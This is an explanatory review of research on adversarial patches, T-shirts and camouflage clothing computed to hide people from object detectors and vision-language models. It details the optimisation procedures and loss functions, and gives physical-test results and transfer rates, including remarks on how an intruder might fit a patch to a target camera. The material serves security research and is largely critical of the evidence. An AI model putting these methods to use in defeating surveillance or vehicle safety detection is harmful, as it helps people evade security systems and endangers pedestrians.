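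Crowds make people harder to detect. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) studied software that counts people passing through the entrance tunnels of a football stadium. The software recorded 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden. In public videos of other crowds, three tracking programs that shared one detector recorded 98 to 99 per cent of crossings when at least three-quarters of the person was visible, but 39 to 47 per cent when less than a quarter was.

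These figures cover detection, tracking and counting together, so the detector does not cause every miss. But the counting rules probably miss few people. When He and colleagues gave one of the systems human-annotated boxes instead of a detector's output, it recorded 173 of the 180 crossings by the least visible people.

An adversarial pattern's attack gain is its success rate minus the rate at which the detector misses people without the pattern. That ordinary miss rate depends on the detection threshold, so the attack gain does too. Suppose a detector misses the wearers of a patterned shirt in 60 per cent of photographs. If it missed people in plain shirts as often as YOLOv12-X missed pedestrians, the pattern would account for 41 of those 60 percentage points at a threshold of 0.25, but only 9 at 0.75.

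Posture, distance and light change the miss rate so much that an average from somebody else's photographs is a poor control. The control should be the same person in the same place and pose, under the same light, wearing a plain shirt of the same cut. If the pattern is on a board held in front of the body, the control should include a blank board of the same size, because the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed people with a hidden hip about 18 percentage points more often, even without any pattern.

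## The printed patch that hid people from a detector

In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium printed a computer-generated patch, about 40 centimetres square, for a person to hold in front of their body. In their demonstration, the YOLOv2 detector drew a box around a person without the patch but not around a person holding it.

Other researchers had already hidden stop signs from detectors. A stop sign is an easier target because it always has eight sides and is usually red, so the designer knows what will surround the pattern. People vary in clothing, size, skin colour and pose, and they may face the camera or turn away. Thys and colleagues knew of no earlier attack on a class of objects that varies so much. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that most later procedures for making patches are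 similar to the one Thys and colleagues used.

### How the program computes a patch

Ordinary training changes the numbers inside a network and leaves the photographs alone. To compute a patch, a program does the opposite: it freezes the network and changes part of the picture. The KU Leuven program first runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and notes where the detector draws "person" boxes. It starts with a square of random pixels as the patch and then repeats four steps:

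1. Rotate the patch at random by up to 20 degrees either way, vary its size, brightness and contrast, and add noise.
2. Paste the altered patch onto each person, always at the same position relative to the box.
3. Run the frozen detector on the new pictures and calculate a loss, which is high when the detector still finds people.
4. Work backwards through the network to find out whether making each pixel of the patch slightly lighter or darker would lower the loss, and change the pixel a little in that direction.

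This is gradient descent, the method engineers use to train detectors. The attack is white-box because the backward calculation passes through the network's internals.

The random changes imitate how a printed board's appearance varies when somebody holds it up to a camera. Without them, the program could produce a pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The technique is called expectation over transformation because the program minimises the average loss (the expectation) over many random changes (the transformations). Athalye and colleagues had earlier used varied poses and lighting in this way to design a 3D-printed object. The KU Leuven version does not tilt the patch away from the camera or bend it, so it doesn't optimise the pattern for a board held at an angle.

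Since the detector supplies the boxes, nobody has to label the photographs. An intruder could therefore compute a patch from footage taken by the camera they want to get past. Thys and colleagues expected this patch to work better than one computed from general photographs, but they did not test this.

### The loss function

The loss has three parts:

L = αL_nps + βL_tv + L_obj

L_obj, the highest objectness score in the picture, is the term that hides people. A person disappears from the output only when every candidate box on them scores below the threshold. Lowering the highest score is enough to achieve this, because once that box scores below another, the program starts lowering the new highest score.

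L_nps is the non-printability score, which comes from earlier work on printed eyeglasses. For each pixel p of the patch, the program finds the nearest colour c that a printer can produce, and it adds up the distances:

L_nps = Σ min |p − c|

The score is zero if the printer can reproduce every colour in the patch exactly.

L_tv is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

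L_tv = Σ √((p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)²)

Here i and j are a pixel's row and column. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel that differs by 0.3 from the one below it and 0.4 from the one to its right adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the sum, while a pixel in an evenly coloured area adds nothing. The term is included to favour smooth patches, because a camera blurs fine speckle.

Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial. If the weights are too high, the patch is smooth and printable but doesn't hide people from the detector. If they are too low, the patch may work on a computer but fail when printed.

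Bagley and colleagues computed a patch by the KU Leuven method without the printability term, so it could use any colour. In purely digital tests, it did worse than the original patch, reducing YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 44.6 per cent, compared with 25.0 for the original. This is surprising, because one would expect the wider choice of colours to help. But they compared only one patch of each kind, and since the program starts from random pixels, some of the difference may be luck.

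### How many people the pasted patch hid

Thys and colleagues measured the effect by pasting patches onto the test photographs in Inria, a collection of pictures of pedestrians. They computed three kinds of patch, which minimised the objectness score, the score for the class "person", or the product of the two. These are YOLOv2's recall figures at a threshold of 0.4:

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
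| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimising the class score | 77.58% |
| Minimising class score × objectness | 39.31% |
| Minimising objectness | 26.46% |

Recall without a patch is 100 per cent because the test counts only people whom YOLOv2 found in the unaltered photographs. The noise patch, used as the control, lowered recall by about 13 percentage points by covering the body, and the best computed pattern lowered it by another 61. The pattern therefore hid about 70 per cent of the people whom the detector would still have found with the noise patch.

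That is a large effect for a single picture, but at the same rate, a detector running at 25 frames a second would still detect the person six or seven times each second.

The test also favoured the patch, because the program pasted it in the same way as during optimisation, with the same random changes. When the patch failed, it was usually off-centre on the person.

### The teddy bear

The confidence score is the product of objectness and the class score, so lowering either far enough should hide a person. The class score was a poor target because YOLOv2's class scores for a box add up to one, so lowering the score for "person" raises the score for something else. The detector was trained on the COCO photographs, whose categories include "teddy bear". One of the patches that minimised the product of the two scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

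An intruder labelled as a teddy bear would not set off an alarm that detects people, but software that records every object would still log something there. The trick also depends on the detector having a teddy bear category, so Thys and colleagues expected such patches to work less well on detectors trained on other categories. Minimising objectness avoids the problem because the detector then finds no object.

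### Holding the patch in the right place

The KU Leuven team also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They write that it seemed to work quite well, but they give no count of frames or detections. Holding it in the correct position seemed quite important, which is unsurprising because the program had always pasted the patch at the same place on the body.

A person holding a board is also likely to cover part of it with their hands. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, tested the effect of this by hiding parts of pasted patches. With the KU Leuven patch intact, AP was 18.6 per cent. It rose to 51.5 per cent at the lightest of three occlusion settings and to 74.7 per cent at the heaviest, so the patch lost most of its effect while much of the pattern was still visible.

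Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the program adjusting all the patch's pixels together, which makes each part of the pattern depend on the others. To fix this, they make random blocks of the patch transparent during the optimisation, so that the remaining blocks have to work without them. At the heaviest setting, a patch computed this way held AP to 45.9 per cent, much better than 74.7, but the detector still kept nearly half of its accuracy.

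### What printing costs

The clearest measurements of the loss from printing come from objects, not people. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. They measured the detectors' confidence in each object without a patch, with a patch added by software, and with the same patch printed as a sticker. These are the averages over the five objects:

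| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches lowered the detectors' confidence only a fifth to a quarter as much as the digital ones did. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the cup and the plant from YOLOv3, but the printed ones would have hidden nothing from either detector.

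Biton and colleagues used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, so a cheap printer was not the reason. They report that 99 per cent of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones, but 78 per cent also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the differences is more informative than the share of pixels that differed. On a scale from 0 to 255, the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 between a digital patch and its printed copy, but only 75 between the repeated photographs.

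These results may overstate how much effectiveness is lost in printing when patches are designed for it. Biton and colleagues used two ready-made attacks with default settings, while the KU Leuven method favours printable colours. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches computed on two detectors at once and reports that they kept their effect after printing and filming.

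Biton and colleagues project the pattern onto the object instead of printing it. They photograph the result, adjust the pattern and project it again, so that the optimisation accounts for the real colours and the camera's noise. This could hide a parked car, but it is little use to someone walking across a yard.

### Patches on film

Tests with people are hard to repeat because nobody stands the same way twice. Bagley and colleagues therefore used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito, and displayed the patches on a screen in front of the cut-outs. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away. The KU Leuven patch and their own patches lowered YOLOv2's scores, but the effect was erratic and generally shrank with distance. Because the patches were shown on a screen, the test did not measure how much printing weakens them.

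A patch works less well at a distance because the camera records it with fewer pixels. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a patch 40 centimetres wide spans about 130 pixels at 5 metres and 22 at 30 metres, so neighbouring colours merge and the fine pattern disappears. Bagley and colleagues tried to prevent this by building patches from small areas of uniform colour. Their patches outperformed the KU Leuven patch at most distances, but both kinds failed in most positions when real people moved and turned in front of the camera.

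Cao and colleagues tested printed patches on a person filmed by a phone inside a moving car. The person stood still, facing the car, with a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper attached to their chest. The car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, including all of the last 4 metres. When the person wore a blank sheet instead, it detected them with a confidence above 0.9.

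The KU Leuven patch produced a gap of only 0.4 seconds in the same test. The comparison may be unfair, because a square patch on A4 paper can be at most 21 centimetres wide, about half the size of the original.

Even the longest gap in detection, 2.3 seconds, was only about a quarter of the approach, which takes about 10 seconds at 7 km/h. The detector must have found the person several times during the rest of the approach, and an automatic braking system could have reacted then. A security system would also have had several chances to raise an alarm. The account of the test leaves out which detector was used to compute the patch, so the result may not be evidence that the patch transfers to other detectors.

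Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested printed patches 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and report high success rates, the highest at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but few security cameras are that close to the people they film. A 24-centimetre patch at that distance fills as much of the picture as the 40-centimetre KU Leuven patch does at 2.5 metres.

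### Trying the patch on other detectors

Faster R-CNN, the detector with a different architecture that resisted the KU Leuven patches, first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Thys and colleagues gave no figures for the effect, but Bagley and colleagues later measured it by pasting the KU Leuven patch and a noise patch onto the Inria photographs. The table gives the AP of eight detectors, with each detector's AP without a patch defined as 100 per cent.

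| Detector | Noise patch | KU Leuven patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2% | 25.0% |
| YOLOv5n | 91.9% | 34.6% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8% | 33.3% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7% | 74.1% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5% | 72.6% |
| DETR | 77.7% | 51.2% |

The patch transferred well to the two smallest versions of YOLOv5 and badly to the largest, where it did only 8 points better than noise. Its effect on Faster R-CNN was about the same as on the medium-sized YOLOv5m. A model's size can therefore matter as much as its design, so an intruder who learns that a camera runs YOLOv5 may still not know whether the patch will work.

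Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches on camera against detectors that they had not used to compute them, but write that the transfer results "were not good enough to be reported". This is the most direct evidence on the situation an intruder would usually face, a real camera with an unknown detector, and it suggests that the patches work poorly there. It is also a reason for caution about papers that show only successful clips, since those papers may have left out similar failures.

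Newer versions of YOLO resist the 2019 KU Leuven patch almost completely. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvSerial* that the patch made YOLOv2 miss 53 per cent of people, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for plain or random patches. But YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n still detected 92, 97 and 95 per cent of people with the patch.

The patch can fail even against YOLOv2 on a different set of photographs. Cao and colleagues pasted it onto people in eight other collections, seven of them driving scenes. YOLOv2's AP was 76 per cent with the KU Leuven patch and 82 per cent with random noise. People usually appear smaller in driving scenes than in the Inria photographs. A patch is fitted to a set of pictures, just as a detector is, so it too can suffer from distribution shift.

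Newer detectors are still vulnerable to the method. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, the KU Leuven procedure reduced the AP of YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 to about 16 per cent on the Inria photographs, apparently after they had recomputed the patch for each detector. The old pattern is out of date, but anyone who can download a detector can still use the procedure to make a new patch that fools it.

### Designing patches to transfer

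Someone who doesn't know which detector they will face needs a pattern that works on many. Thys and colleagues suggested optimising a patch against several detectors at once. Cao and colleagues used only one detector but changed the loss. Their program multiplies each candidate's objectness and class score by its overlap with the largest person in the picture, then lowers the highest product. It also adds empty borders to some photographs during optimisation, so people take up less of the picture, as they do in driving scenes.

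Their best transfer result, in which the detector missed a pedestrian entirely in 52 per cent of images, also needs to be judged against a control. When they compared patches, random noise had the same effect in 16 to 23 per cent of images, depending on the detector, and the KU Leuven patch in only 19 to 32 per cent.

Yan and colleagues use a loss that simultaneously lowers the detector's confidence scores, shifts its boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. They computed patches on seven versions of YOLO and on Faster R-CNN, and tried each patch on all eight detectors. AP on the Inria photographs was below 45 per cent for every pairing of patch and detector. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector each patch was computed on and which it was tested on, so it is unclear whether Faster R-CNN was the hardest to fool or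 the least useful for computing patches.

The few attackers who can query the target do not have to rely on transfer. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a patch's position, colours and size according to the scores the detector returns, within a fixed number of queries. In one printed example, the detector's top label changed from "bicycle" to "motorbike".

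### Transformer-based detectors

The available tests only partly support the idea that a patch on the chest affects transformers less than it affects most YOLO models. Transformers might be less affected because they can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly. Most YOLO models are convolutional networks, which build up their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

In the retest by Bagley and colleagues, the KU Leuven patch lowered the AP of DETR, an early transformer-based detector, by 26 points more than noise did. The effect was much smaller than on YOLOv2 but larger than on Faster R-CNN. Cao and colleagues tried their own patches on RT-DETRv2, a newer transformer-based model, which missed at least one pedestrian entirely in 34 to 46 per cent of images. The figures were 35 to 43 per cent for YOLOv8 and 39 to 52 per cent for YOLO11, so RT-DETRv2 was not clearly harder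 to fool. Both tests used patches pasted into images.

Patterns may also transfer better from transformers to YOLO models than in the other direction. Huang and colleagues designed patterns to cover whole garments. Those computed on YOLO models had success rates of 16 to 62 per cent against Deformable DETR, another transformer-based detector. Those computed on Deformable DETR had success rates of 74 to 75 per cent against YOLO models. If that holds for other models, someone who doesn't know which detector they face would do better to compute a pattern on a transformer. But the comparison includes only one transformer, and its YOLO models are old.

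### Open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for whatever the operator describes in words, instead of a fixed list of categories. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, computed a separate patch for each of eleven models, including open-vocabulary detectors, ordinary detectors and small vision-language models. Their loss uses versions of the KU Leuven terms for printability and smoothness.

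To separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body, they counted only photographs in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey square. They also recorded whether the model produced no box or put one in the wrong place. The table gives their results for the six detectors.

| Detector | Type | Person not located | No box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed categories | 78.3% | 72.8% |
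| YOLO26s | Fixed categories | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed categories, transformer | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open vocabulary, transformer | 63.6% | 49.4% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open vocabulary, transformer | 54.9% | 29.9% |

Open-vocabulary detectors are therefore not safe as a class, although YOLO-World resisted its patch much better than the others did. The five vision-language models failed to locate the person in 9 to 58 per cent of photographs.

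Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot or car may act on the wrong position without any sign of an error. For a security camera, a missing box is usually worse. A missed intruder produces no box, just like an empty yard, so the operator has no reason to suspect a miss. A misplaced "person" box can still set off an alarm, and sometimes it lands on the patch itself, which shows the operator where the intruder is.

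By this standard, the patches did much worse against Grounding DINO in street scenes filmed from a car, which Liang and colleagues had not used to optimise the patches. The Base version of Grounding DINO failed to locate the person in 40 per cent of those pictures but produced no box in only 1.4 per cent. RT-DETRv2 still produced no box in 61 per cent.

All these patches were white-box and digital, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch computed on one model would hide anyone from another. The little evidence on transfer to open-vocabulary detectors comes from older patterns. Liang and colleagues' photographs included people in T-shirts with patterns optimised against earlier detectors, and each of the eleven models located the wearer in at least 95 per cent of those pictures.

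With vision-language models, the patch's success also depends on how the operator words the question. The patch for MiniCPM-V 4.6 succeeded in 9 per cent of photographs with the wording used to compute it, and in 43 per cent when the operator asked for the person's position in different words. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, changing the wording cut the success rate from 14 per cent to below 2 per cent. The person carrying the patch could not know which wording the operator had used.

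## Clothing covered in computed patterns

The KU Leuven patch works much less well on a shirt than on a board. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the patch on their own videos and printed it on a T-shirt. When the wearer walked, YOLOv2 missed them in only 18 per cent of frames.

### Why a flat patch fails on a body

Cloth folds when its wearer moves, and each fold shifts parts of the pattern relative to one another. The KU Leuven program never bent the patch during optimisation, so the pattern had no tolerance for folds.

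The camera also sees less of a patch when the wearer turns. From 60 degrees to the side, a flat patch looks half as wide, and on a rounded chest part of it disappears behind the body. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the "segment-missing problem". Covering the shirt with copies of the patch does not solve it, because the camera records pieces of several copies and often no complete one. In the team's test on the Inria photographs, the whole patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) to 35 per cent. Pieces cut at random from a sheet of copies lowered it only to 83 per cent, while random colours left it at 96 per cent.

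Nguyen and colleagues point out that surveillance systems often have several cameras, so a person who faces one may be side-on to another.

### Modelling the folds

To find out how a shirt deforms, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on one, filmed people walking in it and located the corners of the squares in each frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula that turns the measured shifts of the corners into a smooth shift of every pixel:

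Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(|p − pᵢ|), where U(r) = r² log r

Here Δ is the distance that pixel p, at (x, y), moves in one direction, and the pᵢ are the checkerboard corners. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole shirt, and the sum adds local bends. While computing the pattern, the program applied these deformations along with the usual random changes in size and brightness.

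The resulting T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57 per cent of frames, compared with 37 per cent for a shirt whose pattern was computed without accounting for folds. The success rate fell to 32 per cent when the wearer sat down and dropped sharply when the wearer turned 30 degrees away. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. Xu and colleagues ignored every detection box that scored below 0.7, a high threshold that makes hiding easier.

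Simulated folds do not always help. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) photographed a person in eight adversarial shirts at ten locations. YOLOv2 drew no box around the wearer of their best sweatshirts in about half of the photographs. However, a pattern computed with simulated folds did worse than one computed without them. Wu and colleagues think the folds made the optimisation too difficult. Xu and colleagues measured their folds on a real shirt and tested moving people, which may explain why their results differed.

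Movement remained a problem even for patterns designed to allow for folds. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) describes clothes designed to account for wrinkles, the curve of the body, viewing angle and partial covering. They hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in up to 100 per cent of cases when the wearer stood still and up to 77 per cent when they moved.

### A pattern that works wherever it is cut

In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues designed AdvTexture, a texture in which any piece should fool the detector, so that clothing would still work when the wearer turned. Their program first trains a network that converts a grid of random numbers into a texture of any size. It then freezes the network and optimises a small block of these numbers, which it repeats in all directions like a floor tile. At every step of this optimisation, it cuts a window from the repeating grid, converts it into a piece of texture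 and pastes the piece onto people in photographs. The window's position is random, so the pattern has to work from any starting point.

A tailor made the printed cloth into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wearing them turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, and the team took 192 frames for each garment. Averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, the attack success rate against YOLOv2 was 89 per cent for the dress, 77 per cent for the T-shirt and 29 per cent for the skirt. Random colours had a success rate of 9 per cent. The T-shirt worked best from the front and back and less well from the side, where the camera records less cloth. Its success rate fell to 26 per cent at 7 metres.

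Clothes with patterns computed on Faster R-CNN did even better against that detector, with a success rate of 93 per cent, but the scoring was generous. Hu and colleagues counted the wearer as hidden unless a "person" box had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, so the clothes could be scored as successful even when the detector drew a box around half the body.

In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), a partly overlapping team, later checked how much this mattered by running Faster R-CNN on images of a computer-generated person wearing AdvTexture. The attack's success rate was 99.98 per cent when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 to count as a detection, but 22 per cent when it needed only 0.1. In most of the images, therefore, the detector had drawn a badly fitting "person" box on the wearer, which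 would still have set off an alarm. The success rates for the filmed clothes might also fall a long way at the 0.1 threshold.

### Computing the texture on a 3D body

The 2023 study's own pattern, AdvCaT, looks like digital camouflage made of small coloured rectangles. The program puts it on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, renders the model against various backgrounds and runs the detector on the images. It picks camera angles at random but favours those where the detector still finds the person most easily. It also bends the body and shifts the texture across the clothes, including across the seams, where pieces that touch when worn are far apart on the flat cloth.

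Three actors wore the clothes 3 metres from a camera and turned in a circle, indoors and outdoors. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.1, with 192 frames per outfit, AdvCaT hid them from Faster R-CNN in 86 per cent of frames. A version computed without the bending and shifting hid them in 19 per cent, and random camouflage in none. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that modelling folds is useful.

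The actors were all between 175 and 178 centimetres tall and between 25 and 27 years old, so the test is little evidence of how well the pattern works on people of other builds. Hu and colleagues report success rates above 61 per cent at distances under 4 metres. In digital tests, the pattern computed on Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 92 per cent against Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, but only 18 per cent against YOLOv2.

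### AdvTiles

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026) describes camouflage assembled from small computed tiles. AdvCaT forms its coloured areas around a limited number of movable points, which gives the program little control over the detail within each area. AdvTiles uses 76 tiles, each 64 pixels square, and optimises both their shapes and their arrangement. For each tile, the program can shift the coloured areas, resize them, sharpen or soften their edges, and make their outlines more or less wavy.

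Gradient descent is poorly suited to choosing a tile for each place, because it works in small steps and one tile can't be changed into another gradually. The program therefore keeps a probability for every tile in every place. It draws the picture with a single chosen tile in each place but calculates the gradient as though it had blended all the tiles according to their probabilities. The loss combines the detector's score with penalties for neighbouring tiles that don't fit together, visible seams and heavy use of only a few tiles.

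Wang and colleagues rendered a 3D model of a person in these clothes against 912 street photographs, each altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night. They attacked ten detectors, from older ones such as SSD and Faster R-CNN to YOLOv13, YOLO26 and two transformers, and reported an average attack success rate of 86 per cent.

Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles reached 97.5 per cent, compared with 73.6 for AdvCaT and 12.8 for random camouflage. The table gives results from the digital test at different distances. Its last column is the attack gain, with random camouflage as the control.

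| Distance | AdvTiles | AdvCaT | Random camouflage | Gain of AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.1 points |
| 4.5 m | 94.4% | 40.8% | 24.0% | 70.4 points |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 42.0% | 30.1% | 62.9 points |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 33.5% | 30.1% | 41.7 points |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 29.1% | 32.2% | 28.6 points |

At 9 metres, AdvTiles still hid the person in most images, but random camouflage would have achieved more than half of that success. AdvCaT did slightly worse than random camouflage at that distance. Many security cameras cover a yard or street much longer than 9 metres.

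The team also made real clothes and filmed them indoors and outdoors alongside AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage. AdvTiles succeeded in more than 90 per cent of frames at most viewing angles. AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is the best result so far for clothing that resembles camouflage, but the team doesn't say in the paper's main text how many people wore the clothes or how many frames it counted. If only one person wore them, the rate could be quite different for people of other builds. The comparison with AdvCaT is also hard to judge without knowing which detector each outfit was computed for, because AdvCaT transfers badly to some detectors.

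The results are less certain when a pattern is transferred to a detector it was not computed on. In digital tests, a pattern computed on YOLOv8 succeeded in 97 per cent of images against the older detector FCOS, 76 per cent against YOLOv5 and 63 per cent against YOLO26. Wang and colleagues chose these pairings as examples of good transfer, so some others were probably worse.

### VFACamou

In *VFACamou* (June 2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues designed clothing to hide soldiers from drones. Their program optimises the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can start from a written prompt. One pattern came from the prompt "trunk".

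The loss has a part for the detector and a part for appearance. The detector part penalises overlap between the person and the best-fitting "person" box, so the pattern can lower it by removing the box, moving it away or changing its label. The appearance part pulls the pattern's colours towards standard military ones, such as jungle green, desert yellow or urban grey, weighted according to where the wearer will be, and keeps local contrast close to a chosen level.

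During the optimisation, the program varies the wearer's pose, the light, the direction of view and the person's size in the picture. Without the variation in size, success against Faster R-CNN fell from 93 to 59 per cent. The sizes cover only a modest range, equivalent to moving the camera one and a half times as far away. The camera is never more than 18 degrees above the horizontal, which corresponds to a drone about 10 metres up and 30 metres away. The optimisation does not cover the view from a drone directly overhead, which records mainly the head and shoulders.

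The digital test used eight detectors, with one pattern computed on Faster R-CNN and another on YOLOv8. These are the success rates at an IoU of 0.1:

| Detector tested | Pattern from Faster R-CNN | Pattern from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6% | 78.7% |
| FCOS | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0% | 53.7% |
| RetinaNet | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| SSD | 78.4% | 57.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1% | 66.9% |
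| YOLOv9 | 56.3% | 13.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3% | 24.6% |

The pattern computed on Faster R-CNN did almost as well against YOLOv8 as the one computed on YOLOv8, and better against all seven other detectors. In the AdvTexture tests, clothes with a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN also transferred better, hiding people from YOLOv2 in 62 per cent of cases, while those with a pattern computed on YOLOv2 never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, however, patches from YOLO models transferred better to Faster R-CNN than the other way round. Someone who doesn't know the target detector therefore has no reliable general rule for choosing which model to compute the pattern on.

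For the physical test, one person wore a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers with the pattern from Faster R-CNN, and a drone filmed them outdoors in different poses and from different distances. Yan and colleagues ran five detectors on the video and describe the effect as strong. However, they mention no control outfit, and detectors often miss small figures filmed from the air whatever they wear.

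Yan and colleagues also retested older patterns, and say they trained and tested all the patterns under the same conditions. AdvCaT had succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 99 per cent of its designers' digital images, but its success rate in the retest was below 4 per cent. AdvTexture's was 62 per cent at an IoU of 0.5 but only 12 per cent at 0.1, which confirms the problem with its original scoring. The retest used more varied poses than the earlier tests, and Yan and colleagues had a rival method to promote. Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly, even for the same pattern.

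### Voronoi camouflage

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface among a set of points, giving each point the area closer to it than to any other point. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a June 2026 paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses these diagrams to make patterns of angular patches, similar to the "splinter" camouflage that some armies have used.

The program keeps the colours fixed and optimises only the positions of 256 points. That is 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 for a patch of the same size whose pixels can take any colour. A sharp border between two areas would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so the program blends the colours slightly. The weight of point i at pixel p is

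wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ)

where dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to the point, as a fraction of the pattern's width, and τ is 0.001. A pixel at a distance of 0.050 from a green point and 0.052 from a brown one is 88 per cent green and 12 per cent brown. That difference in distance is only half a pixel, so the pattern still looks sharp.

The researchers attacked YOLOv10b with patterns in five sets of colours. They replaced the clothes of computer-generated people with each pattern and measured AP. As a control, they used the same colours with the points placed at random. With a set of dark colours, AP fell from 70 per cent for the random pattern to 26 per cent for the optimised one. With the other four sets, it fell by 32 to 36 points. Part of the fall may come from badly fitting boxes, since this version of AP averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

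The patterns also worked on other YOLO models from versions 9 to 12, lowering AP by an average of 37 points. The smallest drop was 18 points, on YOLOv9e, a large model. But the same patterns lowered AP by only 4 to 7 points more than random patterns did when pasted as patches onto people in real photographs. This was a harder test, because a patch covers less of the body than a whole outfit, but nobody has yet worn the clothes in front of a camera.

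Colour may be the biggest obstacle to making these clothes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* reports that the optimised shapes lost almost all their effect when given another set of colours. Lightening a single dark green raised the detector's average precision (AP) by about 17 points. Dyes that print slightly wrong, fade in the wash or look different at dusk could therefore weaken the pattern considerably. The paper leaves colour calibration and physical tests to future work.

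### Looking ordinary to people

A pattern that hides someone from software is of little use if it attracts a guard's attention. Early adversarial clothes were garish because the program that designed them could give each pixel whatever colour best fooled the detector. Making the pattern look like camouflage limits the program to a few colours and certain shapes, which may exclude the most effective patterns.

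AdvCaT controls this trade-off with a setting, λ. Each pixel's colour depends partly on nearby control points and partly on a random number, and λ determines how much of that number the program may choose rather than leave to chance. At λ = 0, the program can only move the coloured areas. At λ = 1, it can also freely adjust the speckle within them, which makes the pattern more effective but makes it look less like camouflage. Hu, Chu and colleagues chose λ = 0.7.

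Of these studies of camouflage clothing, only the AdvCaT study included ratings by people. In it, 93 people saw pictures of eight T-shirts and rated how natural each looked on a scale from 1 to 7. AdvCaT scored 4.89, significantly higher than the five other adversarial patterns. The two ordinary shirts scored 5.05 and 6.08. But the raters saw only T-shirts, while the actors in the detection test also wore matching trousers, and a full camouflage outfit attracts more attention on most streets than a camouflage T-shirt.

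The 2026 papers offer less on this point. In the AdvTiles experiments, the pattern seems to have lost no effectiveness by looking natural. It did about as well against YOLOv5 as the most effective conspicuous patterns, which reached 97 per cent when repeated over the whole outfit. However, it was its designers who judged that AdvTiles looks natural, and the main text reports no test with other people.

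As evidence, VFACamou reports that the colour similarity between the pattern and the background rose from 64 to 75 per cent when the program included the appearance part of the loss. Its abstract mentions reduced "human detection rates", but the paper reports no experiment with human observers, so the phrase probably refers to software detecting humans. The Fraunhofer researchers assert that people cannot tell their optimised patterns from other Voronoi patterns. That is plausible, since only the positions of the points differ, but people could still notice the wearer. The researchers say they do not claim physical stealth.

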